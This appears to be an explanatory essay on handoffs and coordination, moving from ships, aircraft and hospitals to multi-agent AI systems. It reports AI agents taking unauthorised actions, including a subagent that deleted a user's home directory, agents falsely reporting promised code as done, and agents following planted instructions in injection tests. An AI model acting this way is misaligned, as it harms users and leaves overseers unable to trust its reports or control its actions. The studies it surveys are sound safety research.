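The give-way ship must keep clear throughout. In the first stage, the stand-on ship needs to hold its course because the give-way ship plans its turn around that course. In the second stage, the stand-on ship should not turn to port (left) for a ship on its own port side if it can avoid it. The give-way ship will probably turn to starboard, so a port turn by the stand-on ship could send both to the same side, much as both aircraft descended at Überlingen.

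Unlike the guidance of 2002, the rule specifies what happens to the priority when someone ignores it. It is hard to judge when the permission to act begins. In an example with invented numbers, a ferry must give way to a tanker, and they are closing at 21 knots. The ferry can get clear in 2 minutes, but the tanker needs 6. The tanker's duty to act begins only 2 minutes before the collision, too late for its own turn to prevent it, so its captain has to use the permission at least 6 minutes before, when the ships are 2.1 nautical miles apart. At that point, the ferry may be ignoring the tanker or may be just about to turn. The captain can sound at least five short blasts to signal doubt, but can't wait long for a response.

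An autonomous ship has to make the same judgement. In North Sea trials reported in 2020, Norwegian researchers tested an unmanned boat against vessels that followed the rules and others whose decisions increased the risk of collision. The boat's software repeatedly simulated several courses and speeds, scored each for collision risk and rule-breaking, and chose the best. The boat can therefore hold course at first and give up its priority when the predictions get worse. But the trials relied on positions that the other vessels broadcast, so they are weak evidence of how the boat would handle a vessel that broadcasts nothing or reports a false position.

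### When stopping makes things worse

Ships and cars can also slow down or stop, which an airliner can't do in flight. Stopping is the usual fallback for a self-driving car that can't continue. It works best when only one car has to stop and others can get past.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left roughly 130,000 customers in San Francisco without electricity and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Local news reports and residents' videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark junctions with their hazard lights flashing while traffic backed up behind them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

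Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that so many requests came at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited too long. The number of successful crossings doesn't show how serious the disruption was, because it doesn't include how many cars got stuck or for how long.

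The confirmation step made sense for one broken traffic light. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally get 10. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. Amazon's servers had the same problem when all their leases needed renewing at once. Both fallbacks depended on a shared service that had enough capacity for scattered failures, but not for a single event that made everyone need it at the same time.

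Waymo said it would improve its emergency procedures and give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars should then send fewer requests for a human check, but they would make some crossings without one. Other large disruptions, such as a mobile network failure, could still leave many cars waiting. If a long wait is likely, a car could stop before the junction or in a side street to avoid blocking an ambulance.

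Moving out of the way has risks too. In San Francisco in October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The safe fallback was to stay where it was, but its software had misjudged the type of collision and didn't detect that she was underneath.

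## Handing over a task together with its restrictions

Ships and aircraft that meet can keep watching each other and react. After a handoff, the agent that did the earlier work may be gone, and the next one often has only the message it received. Suppose a night nurse hands over a patient who must not eat before an operation. The day nurse needs to know four things:

- **The state of the work.** The patient is stable and the operation is at ten.
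- **Who owns it now.** The day nurse looks after the patient, and the anaesthetist decides about food.
- **What is forbidden, and until when.** The patient must not eat until the anaesthetist allows it.
- **The fallback.** If the surgeon postpones the operation, the nurse calls the anaesthetist before bringing a meal.

If the night nurse truthfully reports that the patient hasn't eaten since yesterday but leaves out the instruction not to feed them, the day nurse may respond by bringing breakfast.

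Even the state of the work can be hard to pass on reliably. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, discuss software agents that redesign a cooling plate for a battery. A design agent might save its file successfully without having changed the width of the channels, so a successful save doesn't show that the work is done. They propose that the design agent pass on a fixed reference to the file, its version, what actually changed, which features must stay the same and which questions are still open. They have tested only the software interfaces of this design.

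### What readback can catch

In a readback, the receiver repeats the message and the sender checks it against what they meant. Pilots read back clearances to controllers this way. If pilots misheard 2% of instructions and controllers caught three quarters of the wrong readbacks (invented figures), 0.5% of instructions would go uncorrected.

Readback is much less effective at catching the sender's own mistakes. When the trainee controller in Japan told the wrong aircraft to descend in 2001, an accurate readback could only repeat that instruction. The call sign in the reply would give the trainee another chance to notice the error, but people tend to hear what they expect. Readback also doesn't test whether the receiver understands the situation correctly, since a pilot can repeat every word accurately while looking at the wrong aircraft.

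### Washington, 29 January 2025

Under visual separation, once a pilot reports another aircraft in sight, the controller can hand the pilot the duty to avoid it. This kind of handoff preceded the collision near Washington National airport.

An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac at night, and an airliner was approaching from the south to land on runway 1. One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. The controller asked the airliner's crew to circle and land on runway 33 instead, which brought their approach close to the helicopter's route.

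According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the controller told the helicopter's crew about the airliner when it was still about 6.5 nautical miles away, with its lights among those of several other airplanes. The instructor pilot reported the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller approved. But because of poor radio reception, the crew had not heard that the airliner was changing runways. They did not expect it to come near them, and the NTSB found that the instructor pilot had not positively identified it.

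About a minute and a half later, 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight and told them to pass behind it. One of the pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor pilot again reported the airliner in sight and requested visual separation, and the controller approved it a second time.

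If the controller had insisted on a full readback, it might have revealed the missing instruction, although there was little time left to act on it. It would not have revealed that the crew were probably watching the wrong lights, because a pilot looking at the wrong aircraft also answers "traffic in sight". The controller could have learned more by asking where the airliner was and which way it was heading. If the crew had described an airplane lined up for runway 1, the controller could have recognized their mistake, and at the first exchange there was still time to correct it.

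The airliner's crew had no part in this handoff, though their safety depended on it. The controller did not give them the required warning about the helicopter, and they noticed it only about a second before impact. TCAS cannot issue resolution advisories so close to the ground. In the NTSB's simulations, a modified ACAS Xa that could do so reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%. The helicopter's crew had tablets with an app that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets on these low routes, and their helmets couldn't play the alert.

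The NTSB listed the location of the helicopter route first in its probable cause, along with the FAA's failure to review the route and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. It also cited the crew's ineffective use of visual separation, the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to teach pilots about altimeter errors, which had left the helicopter above its maximum permitted height.

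Several of the 50 new recommendations concern the handoff. The NTSB asked the FAA to train controllers regularly in the proper use of visual separation and to develop a way to alert people when one radio transmission blocks another. It also asked the FAA to study whether helicopters and airplanes should share a frequency when one controller handles both. The FAA had already removed that stretch of the helicopter route from its charts in March 2025. This is more dependable than better phrasing, because helicopter crews there no longer have to take over the duty of visual separation.

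### I-PASS in nine hospitals

Hospitals hand over patients so often that researchers can measure whether a better procedure reduces harm. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied the I-PASS handover programme on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. The contingency plans are fallbacks, and the synthesis is a form of readback: the incoming doctor sums up what they have heard.

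The researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and counted again over the same months a year later. Besides the mnemonic, junior doctors received workshops, role-playing sessions and feedback from senior doctors who watched their handoffs. A nurse at each hospital looked for possible errors in records and staff reports. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

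| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30% across 10,740 admissions. Handoffs took about as long as before, roughly 2.5 minutes per patient. The rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the wards had healthier patients in the second period. Medication errors made up about half of all errors before the programme, and their small fall could be due to chance.

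The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the fall in errors. The nurses who gathered the incidents knew which period they were in, and the two doctors agreed on only about 70% of first classifications. Results also varied widely by hospital. The error rate fell significantly at six of the nine but rose from 22.1 to 26.0 at one, though that could be chance. The largest fall was from 54.0 to 29.8, and without that hospital the overall reduction would be about 17%. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, so better handoffs did not always lead to a measurable fall in errors. Because the hospitals introduced all parts of the programme together, Starmer and colleagues couldn't tell which ones mattered.

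Later studies of I-PASS had mixed results. Starmer and others reported in 2023 that adverse events related to handoffs fell by 47% at 32 hospitals with a wider range of specialities, but the study relied on junior doctors' own reports and again compared results before and after the hospitals adopted I-PASS. In 2018, Parent and others published a randomised trial of an adapted version in intensive care units. Clinicians less often felt unprepared because of a poor handoff, but patients' length of stay and time on a ventilator did not change. The evidence that I-PASS improves handoffs is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular reduction in harm.

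### A restriction that turns into a remark

Language models often rewrite information as they pass it on, so a restriction can start to sound optional even when the next agent is still told about it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* using blockers, conditions that forbid an action until someone meets them. In one example, a company wants to send a document to a vendor before a deadline, but the security team has not approved it. A reviewer correctly reports the missing approval. The handoff then describes approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent tries to send the document.

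In each of the 1,296 episodes in the main experiment, a reviewer with access to all the information correctly identified the blocker. A model then wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action from a fixed list. The executor could read the handoff, the goal and some visible notes, but not the full policy or the hidden approval status. It was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and to stop for an explicit blocker but not for a caveat.

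Sun and colleagues compared five ways of rewriting the handoff against a control that copied the blocker unchanged. They counted a blocker as disabled if the handoff weakened it to a caveat, postponed it or left out details needed to act on it. The table shows the result for a strong version of each rewrite.

| Rewriting | What happens to the blocker | Blockers disabled | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
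| None (control) | It stays as it was | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated compression | Summaries drop the stop, the owner or the fallback | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitting it into a plan | It becomes a change to work already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated reassurance | It gives way to an apparent consensus that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Passing ownership on | The next agent gets an optional check instead of a named duty | 76.7% | 60.8% |
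| Citing a precedent | An earlier approval stands in for the missing one | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Transferring ownership disabled fewer blockers than repeated compression but led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. This may be because a short summary gives the executor little direction, whereas "check this if you think it necessary" seems to let the executor decide. Compression did much less damage when the summary kept a fixed set of fields, disabling 27.8% of blockers and leading to no forbidden actions.

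Sun and colleagues tested ways to repair bad handoffs. They tried each repair on 64 bad handoffs with two executor set-ups, for 128 runs per repair. Four fields describe a blocker: that the action must stop, which condition is missing, who can resolve it and what to do meanwhile. One group of repairs restored these fields, and another left the handoff unchanged but told the executor to check whether it had authorisation.

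| Repair | Executor recognises the blocker | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop label | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the condition, the owner or the fallback | 90.6% to 92.2% | 0% |
| Mild authorisation check, handoff unchanged | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Strict authorisation check, handoff unchanged | 85.9% | 0% |

The mild check prevented nearly all forbidden actions, but 95.3% of the handoffs still had a disabled blocker. If another agent later works from the same record without the check, it may send the document after all. Anyone who tested only the final action would have missed this problem.

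Whenever Sun and colleagues put the fallback back, they also replaced the handoff's recommended action, so the executor received direct advice to do the safe thing. The authorisation checks also displayed possible fallbacks. These additions can't fully explain why the repairs worked, though. In a separate test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop label cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%. Telling an agent to wait was evidently more effective than telling it that approval was missing.

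The percentages are unlikely to carry over to real workplaces. All the tasks were synthetic, and the executor's instructions told it to ignore caveats, which must have raised the number of forbidden actions. In some conditions, including repeated compression, one model wrote the whole series of handoffs in a single response. The results also depended heavily on the model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro chose one in 58.3% of episodes when it used extended reasoning.

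Sun and colleagues checked the scoring of the handoffs with a panel of five other language models instead of people. The panel wasn't shown which condition each handoff came from. Its judgments matched the scoring program's in 93% of cases on whether a handoff still restricted the action, but in only 65% on whether it preserved the owner. The figures for lost owners are therefore much less certain than those for forbidden actions, which the program could compare with a fixed list.

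### Who passes the instructions on

In July 2026, a user asked a Codex coding agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason to study whether a user's restrictions survive delegation. Its benchmark, MasDrift, has 600 office tasks in which an agent may prepare something but must leave the final step for the user to approve. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also has access to the tool that would fax it. The tasks involve no attacks on the system or false information.

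Xu and colleagues gave the same tasks to a single agent, to networks of two to eight peers, and to hierarchies in which one to three levels of supervisors delegated work. The averages below cover five models.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | About 85% | 0.4% |
| Peers | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Supervisors, all depths | 97.1% | 11.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
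| Three levels of supervisors | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Adding levels therefore improved completion slightly and made unauthorised actions about seven times as common. The number of agents doesn't explain the increase in unauthorised actions, because networks of eight peers had as many workers as the deepest hierarchies and rarely took such actions. But deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

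Xu and colleagues' figures only partly support their explanation that agents take unauthorised actions because restrictions get lost in delegation. They report that more than 70% of the losses happened at the first handoff. But with three levels of supervisors, Qwen3.7 Plus took unauthorised actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the language model that judged the records found a lost or weakened restriction in only 1.3%. The judge caught 83% of the losses in a sample labelled by people, so missed cases are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of these agents seem to have overstepped a restriction that had reached them.

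GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. In the same structure, restrictions got lost in 50.5% of tasks, but unauthorised actions occurred in 1.0% because the workers usually held back anyway. When a Sol agent supervised workers running the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, the average rate of unauthorised actions across the supervised structures rose to 24.9%, compared with 1.0% for an all-Sol team and 9.4% for an all-Nano team. This is the benchmark's strongest evidence that handoffs matter, since the mixed team combined a supervisor that often dropped restrictions with workers that didn't compensate. Testing each model on its own can therefore make a mixed team seem safer than it is.

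The benchmark compared two defences. In one, a separate agent reads the user's original request, writes a rule for every tool, and checks each pending action against those rules. In the other, each agent passes the rules on with the task and may tighten them for the next agent but never loosen them.

Tightening prevented every unauthorised action, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary actions that agents attempted and lowered completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points. Supervisors often removed permissions without knowing what the workers would need. In an invented example where each handoff wrongly removes 10% of the permissions a task needs, about 73% remain after three handoffs. A task with four separate steps would then have all the permissions it needs only 28% of the time.

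Checking against the original request reduced unauthorised actions for every model but didn't eliminate them, and it lowered completion by an average of 1.6 points. In these runs the system automatically approved any action that the rules referred to the user, so a real user could have stopped more of the unauthorised ones. A structured record's format isn't enough on its own. A restriction is safer if every agent copies it from the original than if each writes its own version.

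### Asking before work continues

A receiver can also ask the sender about anything unclear. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a small model called AgentAsk that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question, whom to ask and what to say. They first examined 824 logs of agents working together and sorted the errors they found at handoffs into four types:

| Error | Example | Share of errors | Settled by one question |
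|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The sender leaves out a unit | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Wrong information | An earlier calculation contains a mistake | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Unclear reference | Two agents use one name for different things | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Unsuitable receiver | An agent gets a task it can't do well | 6.8% | 49.5% |

The last column comes from later tests with AgentAsk. It counts an error as settled if no further question was needed, which doesn't guarantee that the answer was correct. Unanswered doubts and withheld information also appear in MAST, a broader classification of failures in teams of AI agents.

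AgentAsk learned from examples written by a stronger model, then through trial and error with a penalty for asking too often. Lin and colleagues added it to four existing systems, and average scores on maths, general knowledge and programming tests rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points. Using GPT-5 to ask the questions raised scores by 4.4 to 4.7 points but was slower and more expensive. On one set of maths problems, GPT-5 increased response time by 29% and cost by 34%, compared with 8% and about 5% for AgentAsk.

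These tests show that questions can improve answers. None of them involved an agent that had to refrain from doing something, so they give little reason to conclude that questions also preserve restrictions.

### Choosing a record, a question or a check

A structured record works well if the designer knows in advance what must survive the handoff. For the vendor document, "Do not send until security approves" can have its own field, which later agents may read but not reword. This adds little work, and the I-PASS results suggest that even busy doctors can use a fixed structure without spending noticeably longer on handoffs. However, the record can miss a restriction if nobody created a field for it.

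Asking a question is more flexible, but someone first has to notice that something is wrong. The executor can ask the reviewer who can approve the document if the handoff leaves that out, provided the reviewer is still available. But if approval is described as a formality in the handoff, nothing appears to be missing, so the executor has no obvious reason to ask. The helicopter's crew also had no reason to ask about the runway change, because they didn't know about it.

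Just before taking an action that is hard to undo, such as sending a confidential document, the receiving agent should check for itself that the condition is met. It could look up the approval in the security team's own system, which would also show whether the approval had expired since the handoff. This check takes extra time and requires access to the system, which is probably too much for every minor step. If the approval is missing, the agent should also correct the record so that the next agent doesn't have to rediscover the problem.

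The check has to use a source that the handoff could not have corrupted. Wang and colleagues point out that two agents can write separate reports that agree because both relied on the same faulty model of a part. A simulation agent should therefore look up the design's version itself, whatever the design agent has told it. If a newer design appears while the simulation is running, the results still describe the old one, so nobody should use them to approve the new one.

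## AI agents working in parallel when a partner errs or stalls

Agents working in parallel have to rely on work that their partners haven't finished and may never finish, so they can't check it first, as an agent receiving a handoff can. Agents built on language models mostly coordinate in one of the following ways.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it assumes about a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and workers | One agent splits up the job, starts the workers and combines their results | Workers report truthfully what they did, and the supervisor waits for them |
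| Peers | Agents send each other messages or pass control back and forth | Each agent keeps its promises, answers questions and takes the other's plans into account |
| Shared file with locks | Agents record who is doing what in one file, and lock it before changing it | Every agent takes the lock before writing and releases it afterwards |

A supervisor can deviate as well as a worker. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) describes tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. In the tool's non-interactive mode, a session ends when the supervisor ends its turn, and in four runs this cut off subagents that were still working. The researchers resumed those runs, but an ordinary user would first have had to notice that work was missing. The tool could prevent such cutoffs by keeping the session open until every subagent had finished or timed out, even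 if the supervisor had already ended its turn.

### Twenty agents and one lock

In 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described running many agents on one project. At first, all the agents had equal roles and chose tasks using a shared file, which they were supposed to lock before changing. According to Cursor, they held locks for too long, did not release them, and tried to lock or unlock the file when they weren't allowed to. Some failed while holding a lock, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

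A single lock can slow a team this much even if every agent follows the rule. Suppose each agent needs the lock for 40% of its working time. Only one agent can hold it at a time, so a team of any size can work at most 2.5 times as fast as one agent. A lease would have released a crashed agent's lock, but it wouldn't have stopped an agent from writing without the lock, because the lock worked only if agents obeyed it.

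Cursor then let agents read the file freely but rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. With this rule, an agent that crashes doesn't block the others. If two agents read that task 7 is free and try to claim it, the first write succeeds and the second fails, so the second agent has to read the file again and pick another task.

Cursor found this simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project went long periods without progress. Better locking could not fix this, because no agent was responsible for the hard parts. The company therefore separated planners from workers. In Willison's summary of the later arrangement, planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete.

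This is a company's account of its own experiments. It is good evidence that these failures happen, but weaker evidence of how much each new design helped.

### Programming in pairs

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well two agents work together without a supervisor. It has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code, each working on its own copy. They can send messages at any time, but neither can see the other's changes. A program then merges the two copies and runs the tests for both features. The researchers checked that all the features could work together, so every task was possible. For comparison, they also had a single agent add both features.

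| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |

Pairs of GPT-5 agents solved 42% fewer tasks than a single agent, and pairs of Claude agents solved 45% fewer. The paper gives the overall loss as 30%, 41% or about 50% in different places, so the raw counts are clearer.

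GPT-5 pairs solved about 28% of tasks whether or not they could exchange messages, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. Edits clashed in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% of other runs. But edits in separate places can still be incompatible. In one failed task, the agents agreed on line numbers but never discussed the values their code should use.

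Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it hadn't.
- In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it was done, but the merged code didn't contain it.
- In 26%, communication itself failed. One agent asked which approach its partner preferred and never got an answer.

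Wrong beliefs about the partner were the most common cause, though with only 50 runs the ranking of causes could easily change. Broken promises were hard to catch because the partner had no access to the other agent's copy. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the exact definition of a new function into the message, so that the partner can build against it and check it.

On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be inevitable if each extra agent added another feature that had to pass. If each feature passed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual figures are lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

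Newer models may lose less performance when agents work together. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks with two changes to the same code. When the changes complemented each other, the combined code passed in 86% of cases in a reference run called the oracle, and in 77% both with an orchestrator in charge and with one agent working after the other. When the changes contradicted each other, the pass rates were 62% for the oracle, 58% with the orchestrator and 54% with one agent working after the other. These gaps are much smaller than CooperBench's, but both arrangements have more structure than a pair of peers, and the tasks are different.

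### What goes wrong in teams of agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues had studied a wider range of teams in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They collected more than 1,600 traces, which are step-by-step records of what agents did, from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The shares below are sums of the figures in Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026).

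| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task |
| Checking the work | 24% | Incorrect checks, missing or incomplete checks |

About a third of the failures are in the interaction group. But the most common kind in that group, acting against one's own reasoning, doesn't require a second agent. Excluding this kind lowers the share to about 19%. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 3% of all failures, far below the 42% of CooperBench failures that involved wrong beliefs about a partner. The difference may come from the set-up, since CooperBench has two agents change related code at the same time.

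Meiklejohn writes that human experts annotated every trace. But he also lists a language model that labelled traces and matched the experts' labels 94% of the time, so some of the labelling was probably automatic.

A framework's failure rate applies only to the model and tasks it was tested with. Blogs often repeat another figure from this study, that the frameworks failed 41% to 87% of the time, and Meiklejohn repeats it without naming the models or tasks. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that MetaGPT, one of the seven frameworks, solved 99% of a set of programming problems with GPT-5 and 89% with DeepSeek-V3.

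Silo-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that Meiklejohn also summarises, tested agents on 30 algorithmic tasks in 54 set-ups, with each agent holding only part of the information needed. The agents exchanged the right information but often failed to combine it into a correct answer, so better messages alone would not have helped. Meiklejohn extends this conclusion to most tasks, but algorithmic puzzles are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

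### Breaking a partner on purpose

In fault injection, researchers deliberately insert a faulty agent or message and compare the result with an undisturbed run. This shows how the same run would have gone with a working partner, which traces of real failures don't show. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can insert faults into messages between agents, calls to the language model, and calls to other software.

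*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares how different team structures perform when they contain faulty agents. The structures include a chain in which work passes one way and a group in which messages go both ways. Performance fell least in hierarchical teams, where one agent directs others that also talk to each other. In the MasDrift benchmark, extra levels of supervisors made unauthorised actions more common. Both results can hold because a supervisor can catch a worker's wrong answer and still fail to pass on a restriction.

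Jia and colleagues inserted 15 kinds of fault into three systems that work in different ways. To measure robustness, they took the tasks each system solved without a fault and calculated the share it still solved with one. If a system normally solves 80 tasks and still solves 60 of them with a fault, its score is 75%.

When the researchers inserted plans that couldn't work, MetaGPT scored 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5. MetaGPT passes work down a fixed sequence, so a bad plan affects every later step. Table-Critic, in which a judge can send work back for correction, scored more than 89% with both models. The two systems did different kinds of tasks, so their structure may not explain the whole gap.

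Faulty messages did less damage. MetaGPT scored above 93% when messages arrived repeatedly, went back to their sender or reached the wrong agents. Ordinary code filtered these messages out before they reached the language model.

None of the 15 faults makes an agent stop working altogether, so the results are more informative about partners that err than about partners that stall. The evidence on stalling comes mainly from experiences like Cursor's.

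A team can also cope with a faulty agent by giving it less influence. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of language-model agents withstood faulty members better than teams of traditional agents. It proposes a voting method that gives more weight to agents with higher confidence. The method helps only if confident agents are usually right, and Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence as a known weakness of language models.

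### Does obedience make a worse partner?

MAS-FIRE tests a fault called Blind Trust in Table-Critic, a multi-agent system that answers questions about tables. A generator writes an answer with its reasoning, a judge checks it, and other agents correct any mistake the judge finds. Jia and colleagues instructed the judge to trust the generator unconditionally, then put mistakes into the generator's reasoning. Under this fault, Table-Critic scored 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3.

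Without the fault, Table-Critic solved about 348 of 400 questions with GPT-5 and 313 with DeepSeek-V3. With the fault, it still solved about 22 of those 348 with GPT-5 and 221 of those 313 with DeepSeek-V3. The GPT-5 judge usually obeyed and accepted the mistakes, while the DeepSeek judge often checked the work anyway.

Jia and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can be less robust because it follows instructions more strictly. That describes this test fairly, but it doesn't show that such a model is a worse partner in general. The instruction telling the judge not to check had already removed the safeguard. A model that ignores a harmful instruction may also ignore a useful one, such as an order not to send a confidential document. In the other two systems, the score under Blind Trust was zero with both models.

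Putting errors in a partner's work, while leaving the model's own instructions unchanged, is a better test of how the model copes with a bad partner. When the researchers inserted false information into MetaGPT's work, GPT-5 scored 45% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 23%. GPT-5 could compare the false information with the original task. When an agent's role description in Table-Critic was confusing, DeepSeek-V3 scored 91% and GPT-5 scored 79%, so neither model was more robust in both tests.

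The evidence on newer models is indirect. *INFUSE* (2026) tested whether agents follow instructions that an outsider has planted in material they read. GPT-5 did so in 26.3% of runs, compared with 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5-Nano's lower rate may partly reflect its limited ability, since it completed only 65% of tasks without an attack, while GPT-5 completed 92.5%. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents against attempts to steer them towards worse purchases, and newer models did better. With little reasoning, GPT-5.5 made the best purchase 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%, while GPT-5 was at the bottom of the scale. With more reasoning, Sol reached 90%.

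The experiments on blockers in handoffs come closer to testing trust in a partner, because the executor had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative. GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro often did when it used extended reasoning. This reverses the order under Blind Trust, although the models and tasks differed. Following instructions well therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will trust a bad partner.

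Khatua and colleagues suspect that agents can also trust their partners too little. Training teaches a model to rely on evidence before accepting a claim, but an agent working on a separate copy of the code can't get any, so it may disregard its partner's true statements. Telling agents to be more trusting or more suspicious would fix one problem and worsen the other. If partners include something checkable with their claims, an agent can accept the true ones and reject the false ones.

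### Controls for one organisation and for several

The August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues sorts controls into four groups. Prevention controls stop a failure from starting, and recovery controls limit the damage after it starts. Assurance activities test whether those controls work, and foundational controls supply what the rest depend on, such as identities and logs. For Cursor's shared file, refusing an outdated write would be prevention, and releasing a crashed agent's lock would be recovery. Crashing an agent on purpose to see whether its lock is released would be assurance. That test needs a log of who held the lock, which would be a foundational control.

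Reid and colleagues offer a range of controls but don't prescribe any, because the right choice depends on how much harm a failure could do. Several come from managing people, such as giving each role only the permissions it needs, or not letting the same person start and approve an important action. Experiments with AI agents support some of these controls much better than others.

| Control | Evidence from AI agents | Limit when a partner belongs to another organisation |
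|---|---|---|
| A separate agent checks the work | Experiments: Table-Critic withstood most bad plans, but failed with GPT-5 when the judge had orders to trust | Each side can check what it receives, but perhaps not how the other produced it |
| Ordinary code refuses bad messages or outdated writes | An experiment with MetaGPT's message filter, and Cursor's own account of refused writes | Someone has to run the shared system, and everyone has to accept its rules |
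| Minimum permissions | An experiment: tightening them at each handoff in MasDrift stopped every unauthorised action, but also blocked many necessary ones | An organisation can restrict only its own agents and what others may do in its systems |
| Audit trails | Mainly analogy with human organisations | The other side may not share its records |
| Vetting suppliers and partners | Analogy with human organisations | Impossible if nobody knows who runs the agent |

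The analogy with people is limited. Agents can act faster than a supervisor can step in, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter a program that exists only for one task. Many agents can also share the same design and the same flaw. Like a second inspector, a judge helps only if it catches mistakes that the first agent missed. If both run on the same model and overlook the same mistakes, the judge adds nothing. Using a different model for the judge might help if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

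Reid and colleagues also distinguish deployments by who governs the agents. An organisation that runs every agent can read all the logs and stop any agent. On a platform shared by several organisations, each controls only its own agents and relies on common rules for the rest, whose owners may have different interests. On the open internet there may be no common rules, so the default is to distrust an unknown agent and verify everything it sends.

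In each of CooperBench, MAS-FIRE and MasDrift, one research team set up all the agents, so the results apply most directly to agents within a single organisation. A stall is harder to deal with across organisations. If a travel company's agent reserves the last hotel room and then goes silent, the hotel can't restart that agent or find out whether it is still working. But if the reservation is a lease that expires after a set time, the hotel can then offer the room to someone else.

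## Finding the missing case before an accident does

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. All 26 people on board died, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), in which congressional auditors reviewed the military investigations. The weather was clear, and controllers on an AWACS radar aircraft were responsible for both flights.

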